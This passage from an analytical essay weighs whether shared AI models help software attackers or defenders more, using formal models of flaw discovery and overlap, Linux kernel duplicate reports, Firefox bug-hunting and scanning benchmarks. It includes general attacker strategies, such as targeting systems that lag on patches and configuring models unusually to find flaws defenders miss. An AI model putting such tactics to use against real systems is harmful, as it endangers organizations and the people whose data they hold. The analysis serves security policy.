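Large companies can lag behind too. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government warned the credit agency Equifax, whose staff finished patching within days. But Equifax relied on employees to know which software ran where, and they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory. A model that finds new flaws would not have prevented the breach, because Equifax already had the patch, but a model that tracks a company's software might have.

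Most organizations with such habits have escaped serious attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* attributes this to a shortage of skilled criminals, who could not attack every vulnerable target and ignored those that would pay little. AI weakens this protection because a model can run much of an attack by itself and guide people who know little about computers. It can also hide the patterns that investigators use to identify a culprit, such as reused code and regular working hours.

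Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, explain why a model doesn't have to be good at hacking for a criminal to profit from it. If an attempt costs $10 and a successful break-in brings in $5,000, the criminal breaks even by succeeding once in 500 attempts.

Cheap mass attacks are older than AI, however. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) recalls WannaCry, a program that spread without human help to somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers in 2017. Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier. Anyone who ran a common program without its patches was therefore already exposed, however small or obscure. According to Zhuo and colleagues, AI adds the ability to adapt. WannaCry could exploit only the flaw it was built for, while an AI agent can study an unfamiliar system and look for a way in. The organizations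 with the most to lose are therefore those whose software was too unusual for anyone to write an attack for it.

This argument is about unequal use rather than unequal access, since the lagging organizations are free to download the model too. A supporter of open weights could therefore reply that the model itself doesn't cause the imbalance. But someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider how people will actually use them. The victims will also include people who had no say in how these organizations defend themselves, such as the Americans whose records Equifax held.

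### Does an attacker need only one success?

Withers repeats an old computer security saying that defenders must protect everything while attackers "need only succeed once." Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any given system and tries 300 of them. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

This shows that attackers gain by trying many systems, but not that a shared model helps them more than it helps defenders. If the model lets an attacker try ten times as many systems but also makes each one a tenth as likely to be breached, the chance of at least one success is still 95%. That chance rises if some defenders don't improve their security.

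| | Systems attacked | Chance of a break-in at each | Chance of at least one success | Average number of break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 300 | 1% | 95% | 3 |
| All systems become ten times safer | 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 3 |
| A tenth of the systems do not improve | 3,000 | 1% for 300 of them, 0.1% for the rest | 99.7% | 5.7 |
| The attacker tries only systems that have not improved | 3,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 30 |

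In the third row, the tenth of systems that stayed at 1% suffer more than half of the break-ins. The uneven spread of defense causes this damage, and an attacker's need for only one success just makes it easier to notice.

The last row shows that attackers who are good at picking out the weak systems in advance get ten times as many break-ins as before, even though most systems have become ten times safer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will make weak systems easier to pick out. Existing tools can scan most of the internet's addresses in minutes, and a model could then probe each machine to work out which version of a program it is running.

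The saying also applies in reverse when an attack takes several steps, because the defender then needs to succeed at only one of them. Lohn lists the attacker's need to get past every layer of protection as one of the standing advantages of defense. Suppose an intruder must take five steps inside a network to reach the valuable files and has an 80% chance of going unnoticed at each step. The chance of completing all five unnoticed is only 33%.

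### A million rare flaws

Anderson considered a related analogy, in which bandits in the Wild West can gather to rob any bank they like while the sheriff's men have to guard every bank. He accepted that an enemy government might study some dull part of an operating system far more closely than volunteers would. But he argued that if flaws are scattered at random, an attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one part of the program. He thought the number and rarity of the flaws mattered more.

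His extreme case is a program with a million flaws, each so well hidden that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker would find one of the million in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours, 1,000 times as long, would find about 1,000 flaws, but there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

Anderson's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes some flaws are much easier to find than others. When all flaws are equally rare, defenders have no easy ones to remove first, and each repair makes the program safer by only one part in a million.

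Eric Rescorla drew what Anderson called a disturbing conclusion from this. If flaws are independent, publishing a fix may do more harm than good, because it barely protects the people who install it and shows attackers how to break into the systems of everyone who hasn't. The use of Mozilla's patches to attack Firefox shows that the danger to people who haven't installed a fix is realistic. How much a fix protects those who do install it depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they often do, the program is unlike Anderson's extreme case, and fixing flaws is worthwhile.

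### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

Replies to these arguments start from the fact that defenders own the systems under attack. Defenders know those systems better than attackers do, and they can watch for behavior that an attacker can't avoid. Someone who wants to steal files has to copy them, and a ransomware gang has to encrypt them. For this reason, even *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that defenders will eventually gain "a decisive advantage" in spotting intruders. It adds, however, that each company would have to fit the detection tools to its own network and pay to run them continuously, which lagging organizations are the least likely to do.

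Defenders can also slow an attacker down. If a system locks out an intruder after 30 attempts instead of 300, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of a break-in falls from 95% to 26%, however fast the intruder's model runs. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, argues that such "delays and frictions" could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers. It says this depends on AI doing the defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up with the faster discovery of flaws, and that the advantage is far from guaranteed. Delays also do little against an attacker who tries each of 300 companies once.

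One defender's discovery can protect everyone who uses the same program, including organizations that have never run an AI model, but only if the fix reaches them. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites and devices use to encrypt their connections. The repair was simple, and the owners of web servers could install it quickly. People with industrial controllers or network equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Devices whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received the fix.

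Chismon does think AI can be useful for defense. His agency is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which describes how AI could greatly improve defenders' ability to harden systems and detect threats. Martin reports that Chismon advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing reports about new threats for human analysts. Before organizations automate anything else, Chismon wants them to consider how many systems the automation could affect, how badly and how predictably, how critical those systems are, and whether a mistake could be undone.

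### Which of these facts could change

Defensive mistakes will always affect systems that people depend on, so that part of Chismon's argument is likely to last. The need for a person to approve each action is less likely to last, because a company has less reason to wait for approval when it can test a patch on an accurate copy of its network and reverse it within seconds if something breaks. Chismon calls safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda for it.

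The argument about running costs depends on prices and budgets, which can change quickly. Withers writes that the net advantage "is not predetermined" and recommends funding research that favors defense. Lagging organizations can also become less vulnerable, but slowly. A small firm gets some of the protection of a much larger company if it switches to software that its supplier updates automatically. But replacing old systems can take years, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that if attacks rise quickly, many firms will be trying to hire the same few specialists at once.

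The outcome in Anderson's extreme case depends on how fast both sides can search. He did not consider a tool like a shared AI model, but we can use his numbers to estimate its effect. If a defender tests the program with a million flaws for a million hours, which 1,000 copies of a model could do in six weeks, an attacker working at ordinary speed would still need about 1,000 hours to find a flaw afterwards. If a shared model makes both sides ten times faster, the attacker needs only about 100 hours, because the defender still finds only 1% of the flaws. But if it makes both sides 10,000 times faster, the defender finds all but about 45 of the million flaws, and the attacker needs about 2,200 hours.

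## The case that attackers gain first and defenders later

In Anderson's example of a million rare flaws, a modest speed-up on both sides helps the attacker and an enormous one helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sensible to assume this kind of reversal by default for many forms of conflict. In their model of the search for software flaws, as both sides increase their effort equally, the balance shifts first toward attack and later toward defense.

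### Ten flaws and two searchers

The model counts zero-days, which here means flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. An attacker who spends A units finds A flaws. Defenders who spend D units find and fix D flaws. (Neither A nor D can exceed N.) Each flaw the attacker finds has a (N−D)/N chance of being one that the defenders missed, so the average number of zero-days the attacker holds is

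A × (N−D)/N

If a program has 10 flaws and each unit of spending finds one, then when both sides spend 2 units, the attacker finds two flaws and the defenders miss eight of the ten. The attacker then holds an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days, or flaws the defenders don't know about. That number rises to 2.5 if both sides spend 5 units and falls to 0.9 if both spend 9. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Later the defenders have already found and fixed most of what the attacker finds.

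When both sides put in equal effort, the attacker's holdings peak once the defenders have found half the flaws. A sudden jump in productivity, such as from a new AI model, can take a program past that peak in one step. Under the formula, if both sides become m times as productive, the attacker gains only if the defenders had been finding less than 1/(m+1) of the flaws. That threshold is one third for a doubling and one eleventh, or about 9%, for a tenfold improvement.

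The effort needed for an attack follows the same pattern. An attacker who wants one zero-day in the ten-flaw program needs 1.25 units of effort when defenders spend 2, 2 units when they spend 5, and 10 units when they spend 9. The ratio of the defenders' effort to the attacker's therefore rises from 1.6 to 2.5, then falls to 0.9.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each unit of effort is as productive as the last until no flaws remain. They report that the pattern still holds if searching becomes less productive over time, or if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Their conclusion differs from Anderson's because of another assumption, that a program has a fixed number of flaws, all equally easy to find, so a search can finish. Anderson assumes flaws of every degree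 of rarity, so testers never run out of them.

The average number of zero-days an attacker has can also be a poor guide to how long the danger lasts. An attacker may need only one, and the chance of having at least one doesn't change in step with the average. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't calculate this chance, but it is easy to work out if we assume each side finds exactly one flaw per unit of effort.

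| Effort by each side | Zero-days the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When defenders have found nine of a program's ten flaws, an attacker who has searched equally hard very probably still has a way in. If the program has 1,000 flaws, such an attacker has fewer than one zero-day on average only once the defenders have found 999. If an attacker can do damage with any single flaw, defenders therefore benefit little until their search is almost complete. They benefit sooner if an attack needs several flaws at once, as the attack on the newest versions of Firefox did.

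### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early advantage "gap exploitation" and the later stage "defensive saturation." They also found both stages in a model of ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and an invader loses two soldiers for every defender at the point of attack. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one division, the invader sends its whole division to one crossing, where a tenth of a division stands, and 0.8 of a division gets through. With three divisions each, 1.2 divisions get through. With five each, half a division stands at every crossing and nobody gets through.

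Four conditions together guarantee the pattern, although it can also appear without them.

- *Local defense superiority.* Defenders who fully cover a weak point make it useless to the attacker. In software, this means that a flaw both sides have found does the attacker no good.
- *Defensive saturation.* With enough effort, the defenders can fully cover every weak point.
- *Gap exploitation.* At some lower level of effort, the attacker covers at least one weak point much better than the defenders do.
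- *Aggregative success.* An attack that fails at every point fails as a whole, and an attack that works at one point achieves something.

Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. If an interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, a ship with one interceptor per missile can expect one hit from a salvo of 10 and ten hits from a salvo of 100. Defenders would start to gain only if they could fill the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They therefore expect equal growth in missiles and interceptors to help the attacker at every level. An alarm that catches a fixed share of intruders has the same weakness.

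For software, the first condition is the most doubtful. The model has a single round and does not account for time, so a flaw counts as harmless if both sides find it, even if the attacker found it months earlier or users have not installed the fix. Either delay lets attackers gain more than the formula predicts.

### What can stop the turn from coming

Attackers keep gaining if defenders never cover much of the software. Suppose a program has a million flaws and each side finds 1,000 of them. The attacker holds 999 zero-days on average. If both sides double their effort, the attacker holds 1,996, so the defenders' work makes almost no difference. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that when defenders cover this little, their model's result is consistent with Eric Rescorla's doubt that finding and fixing flaws does much good. It is also consistent with Withers's worry about companies that can't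 afford to scan most of their systems. People who disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain may therefore accept the same formula but differ on how much of the software defenders can cover.

Coverage can also stay low if defenders have more to protect. Lohn expects AI to produce more code and more services, and perhaps more complex ones. If the number of flaws grows tenfold and both sides search ten times as hard, defenders find the same share as before, but the attacker holds ten times as many zero-days.

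Some flaws cannot be fixed. A flaw in a chip may have no repair, or only a software workaround that slows the machine down, and Lohn notes that the owner may prefer to accept some of the risk. Suppose defenders can fix only eight of every ten flaws they find. In the ten-flaw program, equal efforts of 2, 5 and 9 then leave the attacker with about 1.7, 3.0 and 2.5 usable flaws, and two remain even after a complete search. If defenders can fix only half of what they find, the attacker's total never starts to fall and reaches five after a complete search. Knowing about a flaw that cannot be fixed still has some value, because the owner can disconnect the device.

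New flaws are harder to add to the model because it must then track time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats a program's open flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when someone patches or exploits it. In one example, everything happens four times faster, including the arrival of new flaws. The typical number of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

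About 41% of new flaws ended in an exploit both before and after the fourfold speed-up. The balance would be unchanged by that measure, but victims would face four times as many attacks. The defenders' AI did help, since exploits rose higher, to 13.23 per unit of time, when only the attackers and the arrival of flaws sped up. Yun and colleagues tested their general approach on more than 4,000 real flaws in open-source software, but the fourfold speed-up is an illustration. If AI made both sides faster without producing more flaws, exploits could not quadruple, because there would not be enough flaws to exploit.

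*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) holds the arrival rate of new flaws constant and assumes that attackers attract one another, so the number of attackers on a flaw grows until someone patches it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth is slower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they clear the patching queue. At the start of the main example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and clear them at 0.20, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times. Both sides then double their abilities. The clearing rate rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate reaches only 0.50, while the growth rate of attackers reaches 0.55. The average number of exploits becomes infinite because a few flaws that defenders are slow to discover attract enormous numbers of attackers.

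The example proves that equal improvement can hurt defenders, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers don't finish any faster. The crowd of attackers grows at the rate at which they arrive minus the rate at which they finish and leave. Cosandal and colleagues double the arrival rate and hold the finishing rate fixed, so the growth rate more than triples. If attackers also finished twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Even with the finishing rate fixed, a 20% improvement on both sides cuts the average to about 18, though large enough improvements make it infinite. Defenders would then gain first and attackers later, the reverse of what Garfinkel and Dafoe predict.

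### The dangerous transition

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar forecast without a formula. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he argued that defense was losing because it relied on people. Defenders needed people to tell real attacks from false alarms, but people are slow and get bored with repetitive work, while computers can launch attacks in milliseconds. Schneier expected AI to take over much of this work and bring defense "up to par with offense." Chismon's argument, made eight years later, challenges this step, because AI can't remove the delay if a person has to approve each defensive action.

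Nine months after that essay, Schneier (2018) described a possible long-run future in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*. Flaw-finding tools would be built into every compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run. Once software is in use, defenders have to repair every copy, even when they find the same flaws as attackers. Developers could avoid this by finding the flaws before release. Most new flaws would then never reach users, which would answer much of the worry about them, and Schneier wrote that he would bet on such a future.

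He also expected "a dangerous ride" on the way there, because people would first use the new tools on existing software. Many internet-connected devices have no engineers to write patches for them and no way to install patches. The danger would therefore last as long as people kept using old software and devices, however good the tools became.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, similarly warned policymakers that flaw-finding tools could help attackers most at first. They limited the forecast to tools that let people do more of what they already do. A tool that does something new, such as finding kinds of flaws nobody thought to look for, would add to N and could put software that seemed nearly finished back near the start.

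Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders later, but for a different reason. It expects attackers to have an early advantage because slow and costly compliance procedures delay defenders' adoption of AI. In the long run, it expects security companies to benefit from training defensive models on the huge amounts of data they collect from their customers' networks. The difference matters for policy because faster adoption by defenders would remove that early advantage, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model attackers gain first even when both sides adopt the tool on the same day.

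In their model, defenders benefit from searching harder than attackers. If defenders always put in twice as much effort, the attacker's stock of zero-days in the ten-flaw program peaks at 1.25 instead of 2.5. Early access to a new AI model could have a similar effect if defenders use the time to search.

Lohn's 2025 brief for CSET argues that a defensive advantage depends partly on reliable AI. But AI developers are rewarded for showing off new abilities, which suits attackers, who need novelty and can tolerate errors. Defenders need AI that can adjust thousands of settings or write routine patches without breaking anything. Lohn therefore recommends that research funders, model evaluators and journalists give more credit for doing simple tasks consistently.

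He thinks the balance would move furthest toward attack if AI became very good at finding new flaws. To limit that danger, he recommends paying for software whose makers can prove mathematically that it has no flaws of certain kinds, which leaves none of those flaws for AI to find. Only a few small pieces of software and hardware met this standard when he wrote. He also recommends live patching, which repairs a system without shutting it down, because administrators already postpone updates that force a restart. Proven software reduces the number of flaws in the formula, and live patching makes it more likely that the flaws defenders find are actually fixed.

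Lohn also advises the owners of critical systems to rehearse for a sudden surge in new flaws. Until fixes exist, their best option may be to switch some systems off, and he wants them to settle in advance who can make that decision.

### Why the whole of cyber conflict has no single answer

The model covers only the number of zero-days an attacker holds in a given piece of software, while Lohn's longer survey covers cyber conflict as a whole. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict from a list by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. He considered how each would change at several levels of AI progress, from the technology of the time to systems that exceed what seem to be hard limits. He listed 44 expected effects and concluded that cyber conflict is too varied for one answer.

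If people reach most online services through a few AI companies, defenders have fewer connections to watch, but a failure at one of those companies affects everyone. AI can write patches faster, but writing them was rarely the slow part. Lohn thinks AI could help more by testing whether an update will break something. Attackers and defenders with access to the same models may not be able to use them equally well. Defenders can run a large model on their own servers, while an attacker inside their network must use a small one or risk setting off alarms by sending data out.

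The answer also depends on what one wants to protect. CSET stresses in the brief that attackers and defenders have many different goals. Lohn asks whether lower costs for everyone would favor defenders, who now spend much more, or attackers, who could use the savings to attack more often. He doubts that attackers would clearly gain if the extra attacks stole more data but caused fewer or shorter shutdowns of critical systems.

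Lohn's survey is good evidence that the question is too broad. But it gives no reason to think that the 44 effects cancel out, because Lohn did not estimate their size and calls his assessments preliminary. The survey is also compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, since a browser, a hospital network and a factory controller can be at different points on the same curve.

### Which side of the peak a system is on

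Mozilla believes that Firefox is on its way to saturation. After Anthropic's Mythos model helped it find 271 flaws, which it fixed in April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* said that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Mozilla's engineers had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. They reasoned that Firefox's modular design, which was meant to let people check the code, limits how strange its flaws can be. They also argued that finding flaws with little effort removes an advantage long held by attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw.

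EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the newer model soon found 81 more flaws and suggested fixes. Because a different model did the second search, and the amount of computing used in each search is unknown, the drop from 271 to 81 can't show whether flaws in Firefox have become harder to find.

A better sign would be the yield, the number of new flaws the same model finds per hour of search. If the flaws are finite and equally hard to find, and the search is random, the yield is proportional to the number of flaws left to find. The number of flaws the attacker holds then peaks when the yield has fallen to half its starting level. But a falling yield alone proves little, because the yield also falls in Anderson's model, where the flaws never run out.

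The two cases differ in how fast the yield falls. Suppose a model finds flaws at a rate of 100 per 1,000 hours after 1,000 hours of searching, and 50 per 1,000 hours after 2,000. In Anderson's model, the yield halves each time the total search time doubles, so after 10,000 hours the rate would still be 10 per 1,000 hours. In a program with a finite number of flaws that are equally hard to find, the yield halves with every further 1,000 hours, so the rate would by then be about 0.2. Defenders could tell which case they were in by recording their search hours.

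They would also need to know when each flaw entered the code. If most of the 81 flaws were in code written since April, Mozilla may have found nearly all the old ones, and its main task would be to check new code before release. If most were years old, the earlier search missed them, and an even better model may find more.

The effort spent on repairs gives another hint about whether saturation is near. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts security fixes at 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is optimistic that his engineers can fix the flaws before criminals use them. If saturation is near, the 27% should soon begin to fall, although it could also fall if Mozilla moved engineers to other work.

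Total counts of flaws are much less informative. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) quoted a comment that 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded had come to light in a single month, and he agreed that "it is a new world out there." Such a surge would occur before or after the peak, because it reflects how hard people are searching rather than how many flaws remain. Counts of attacks are ambiguous too, because a rise could come from better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

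The most direct test of saturation is to search the latest version of a program with the models that attackers have. If those models find no usable flaw, the program has reached saturation against those attackers, at least until they get a better model. Firefox had not reached it by October 2026. Six months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws, Epoch AI's researchers still had an unpublished flaw that they could use against the newest versions.

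## Vulnerability scanning: whether both sides find the same flaws

The unpublished Firefox flaw was useful for an attack only because Mozilla had not also found and fixed it. The danger from a shared model therefore depends on overlap, the share of the flaws found by one side that the other also finds.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, so if each side finds x of a program's N flaws, the attacker keeps x(1 − x/N) zero-days. But two people who give the same model the same code may get similar results. Suppose the defender is certain to find a share c of the attacker's flaws and finds the rest only by luck. The attacker then keeps

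(1 − c) × x(1 − x/N)

If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker keeps 90 zero-days when c is 0, 45 when c is 0.5 and 9 when c is 0.9. (The formula slightly flatters the defender, who has fewer finds left over for lucky matches once some matches are certain. An exact count gives 47 and 9.9 instead of 45 and 9.)

High overlap can save the defender a lot of searching. Without it, the defender would have to find 910 of the 1,000 flaws to leave the attacker with 9. But 9 zero-days are still more than enough for an attacker who needs only one. In this example, the average number left to the attacker falls below one only if c is about 0.99.

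### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

The best-known evidence of overlap comes from the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April, longtime kernel developer Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security mailing list now received duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug. He said this had never happened before. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to "AI slop." Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, and most of them were correct.

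By the end of April, different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* by Greg KH (2026), or Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases. Clemens Lang, another developer in the same discussion, was seeing independent groups find the same flaw during its embargo, when it is kept secret while a fix is prepared.

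On May 17 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable," as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) reported. He blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools." Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that a fix had come out a week or a month earlier. He said that keeping the list private made the duplication worse because people could not see each other's reports.

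The kernel's developers responded with a new rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day." Reporters are still not allowed to publish a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug.

Torvalds had argued that a flaw is not secret if someone can find it with standard AI tools. In an email replying to this proposal (Peisach 2026, *Documentation*), the developer Joshua Peisach objected that even if anyone could find a flaw, very few people may have found it, and announcing it draws attention to it. His example was Dirty Frag, a flaw that someone published on GitHub and promoted with its own web address before a patch existed.

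Peisach's distinction matters because daily duplicates don't prove that any two people find mostly the same flaws. Suppose 100 researchers each find 10 flaws at random in a program that has 10,000. Any two researchers have only about a 1% chance of sharing a flaw, yet about 48 of the 1,000 reports will repeat an earlier one. The timing is harder to explain by chance, since random searches would spread the matching reports over months. Matching reports on the same day suggest that people with the same tools find the same flaws in roughly the same order.

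The most useful figure would be the share of new reports that repeat an earlier one. It estimates the chance that an attacker who searches like the reporters will find something the developers already know about. In the example, that chance is almost 10% by the end, far higher than the overlap between any two researchers, because the developers have the results of all 100 searches. Neither Tarreau nor Torvalds gives this figure for the kernel.

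Researchers tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw long before they had AI models. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other software and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The estimates differ partly because Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that the exploits' owners had kept secret, while Herr, Schneier and Morris studied reported flaws.

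### One model, two scans

A direct way to measure overlap is to run the same model on the same code twice. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did this with 24 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. They scanned about 150 files from a program that passes companies' requests to AI models. The program's flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorized them. After removing duplicates and checking the reports, they had 265 distinct security flaws.

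| Model | Flaws in first scan | Flaws in second scan | Flaws in both | Overlap (both ÷ average scan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 90% |

If a defender scanned this program once with GLM-5.3 and fixed every flaw the scan found, an attacker who scanned the original code with the same model would still have about 39 of 121 flaws left to exploit. The overlap was between 60% and 77% for 21 of the 24 combinations.

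Part of this overlap is due to chance, because the program is small and each scan found a large share of its known flaws. Two random samples of the 265 known flaws, the same size as GLM-5.3's scans, would share about 55 flaws, compared with the 82 that its scans shared. In the formula, c is about 0.4 if the program has no other flaws and closer to 0.7 if it has many more. In both cases, the attacker still has 39 flaws that the defender's scan missed. In a program as large as the Linux kernel, where a single scan finds only a small share of the flaws, fewer matches would be due to chance.

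Gemma 4, a small model, has the highest overlap in the table because it finds little beyond the most obvious flaws. A defender who relies on it will get nearly the same list every time and miss most of what GLM-5.3 can find.

Defenders can scan more than once. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 published flaws in eight open-source projects. The researchers work at AISLE, the security company that originally found the flaws with its own AI system. Each model searched four times, and on average a single search found only 68% of the flaws that all four found together. The researchers told the models which files to examine, but in practice each side must choose where to look, so the overlap between the flaws they find could well be lower.

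Whether both sides find the same flaws also depends on the type of flaw. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models scan small JavaScript programs five times each and compared their findings with those of a conventional scanner sold by the security company Snyk. Of the models' findings that the scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five scans. Only 14% of their other findings did, and half of those other findings appeared just once. Some of them may be mistakes, which probably recur less often than real flaws. If many are real, however, attackers and defenders overlap most on the flaws that defenders could have found without AI.

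### Different models and different instructions

Two sides with equal access can choose different models. In the experiment by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the best combination found 160 of the 265 flaws in its two scans. The other 23 combinations found the remaining 105, and 38 flaws were each found by only one combination. The wider study confirmed 65 more defects that all 48 scans had missed, counting ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

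Defenders can find more flaws cheaply by mixing models. In tests by Simecek and colleagues, four searches with the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws and cost $128, while twelve searches split among three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66.

Attackers can mix models too, or give the same model different instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave some models a map of which functions in the program call which others. The models then reported fewer passwords left in log files and more flaws that let an outsider make the server send requests of their choosing. An attacker can therefore reduce the overlap with defenders' findings by setting up a popular model in an unusual way. Attackers can also test each flaw against the latest version of the program and discard those that no longer work, but defenders have no similar way to learn which flaws an attacker holds.

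### Easy flaws and hard ones

Some flaws are much easier to find than others. When Simecek and colleagues gave the models a short briefing on each project, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all missed another 11. Of the 21 easy flaws, 18 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 hard ones were in C, the language of widely used networking and encryption software such as curl and OpenSSL. AISLE's system had found all 11, so an attacker with a comparable system could find them, while a defender with only the cheap models would miss them.

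A single figure for overlap doesn't show this difference. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and any scan has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Scans are independent, and the defender fixes everything it finds.

| Scans by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender also finds | Zero-days the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
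| 1 | 50 | 82% | 9 |
| 2 | 59 | 86% | 8 |
| 5 | 70 | 83% | 12 |
| 10 | 83 | 86% | 11 |
| 20 | 94 | 94% | 5 |
| 50 | almost 100 | 99.7% | 0.3 |

The overlap never drops below 80%, but the attacker's stock of zero-days rises by about half between the second scan and the fifth. By then both sides have found nearly all the easy flaws and are searching for hard ones, and they seldom find the same hard flaw. The stock shrinks toward zero only after many more scans. The overlap on a first scan is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when both sides search harder.

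If the defender scans ten times and the attacker only once, the attacker keeps fewer than two zero-days on average.

### What happened under Project Glasswing

These experiments involved no real attackers. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses public records of software flaws to study Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for its Mythos model. Attackers did not have Mythos, so the study measures the effect of a head start, not of equal access. It still gives some idea of whether defenders with a better model find the flaws that attackers are using.

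Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied 13 large American organizations. Twelve, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, were partners when the program began in April 2026, and IBM joined in May. He compared the number of flaws disclosed each month in their products with the number in those of 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic does not let Chinese-owned companies use its models, so these firms never had Mythos. They had Chinese models, but GLM-5.2, one of the best, scored 21.4 on an exploit-building test on which Mythos scored 57.2.

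The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more the first group's disclosures grew than the second's and attributes the difference to Mythos. It assumes that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no clear divergence in the months before the firms got access, and no effect when he repeated the calculation as if the program had started a year earlier. He also looked for signs that China had begun to hold back more flaws after the launch, and found none.

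As a check, Mosk compared the 13 organizations with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. The comparison stops in May because Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the program in June without naming them.

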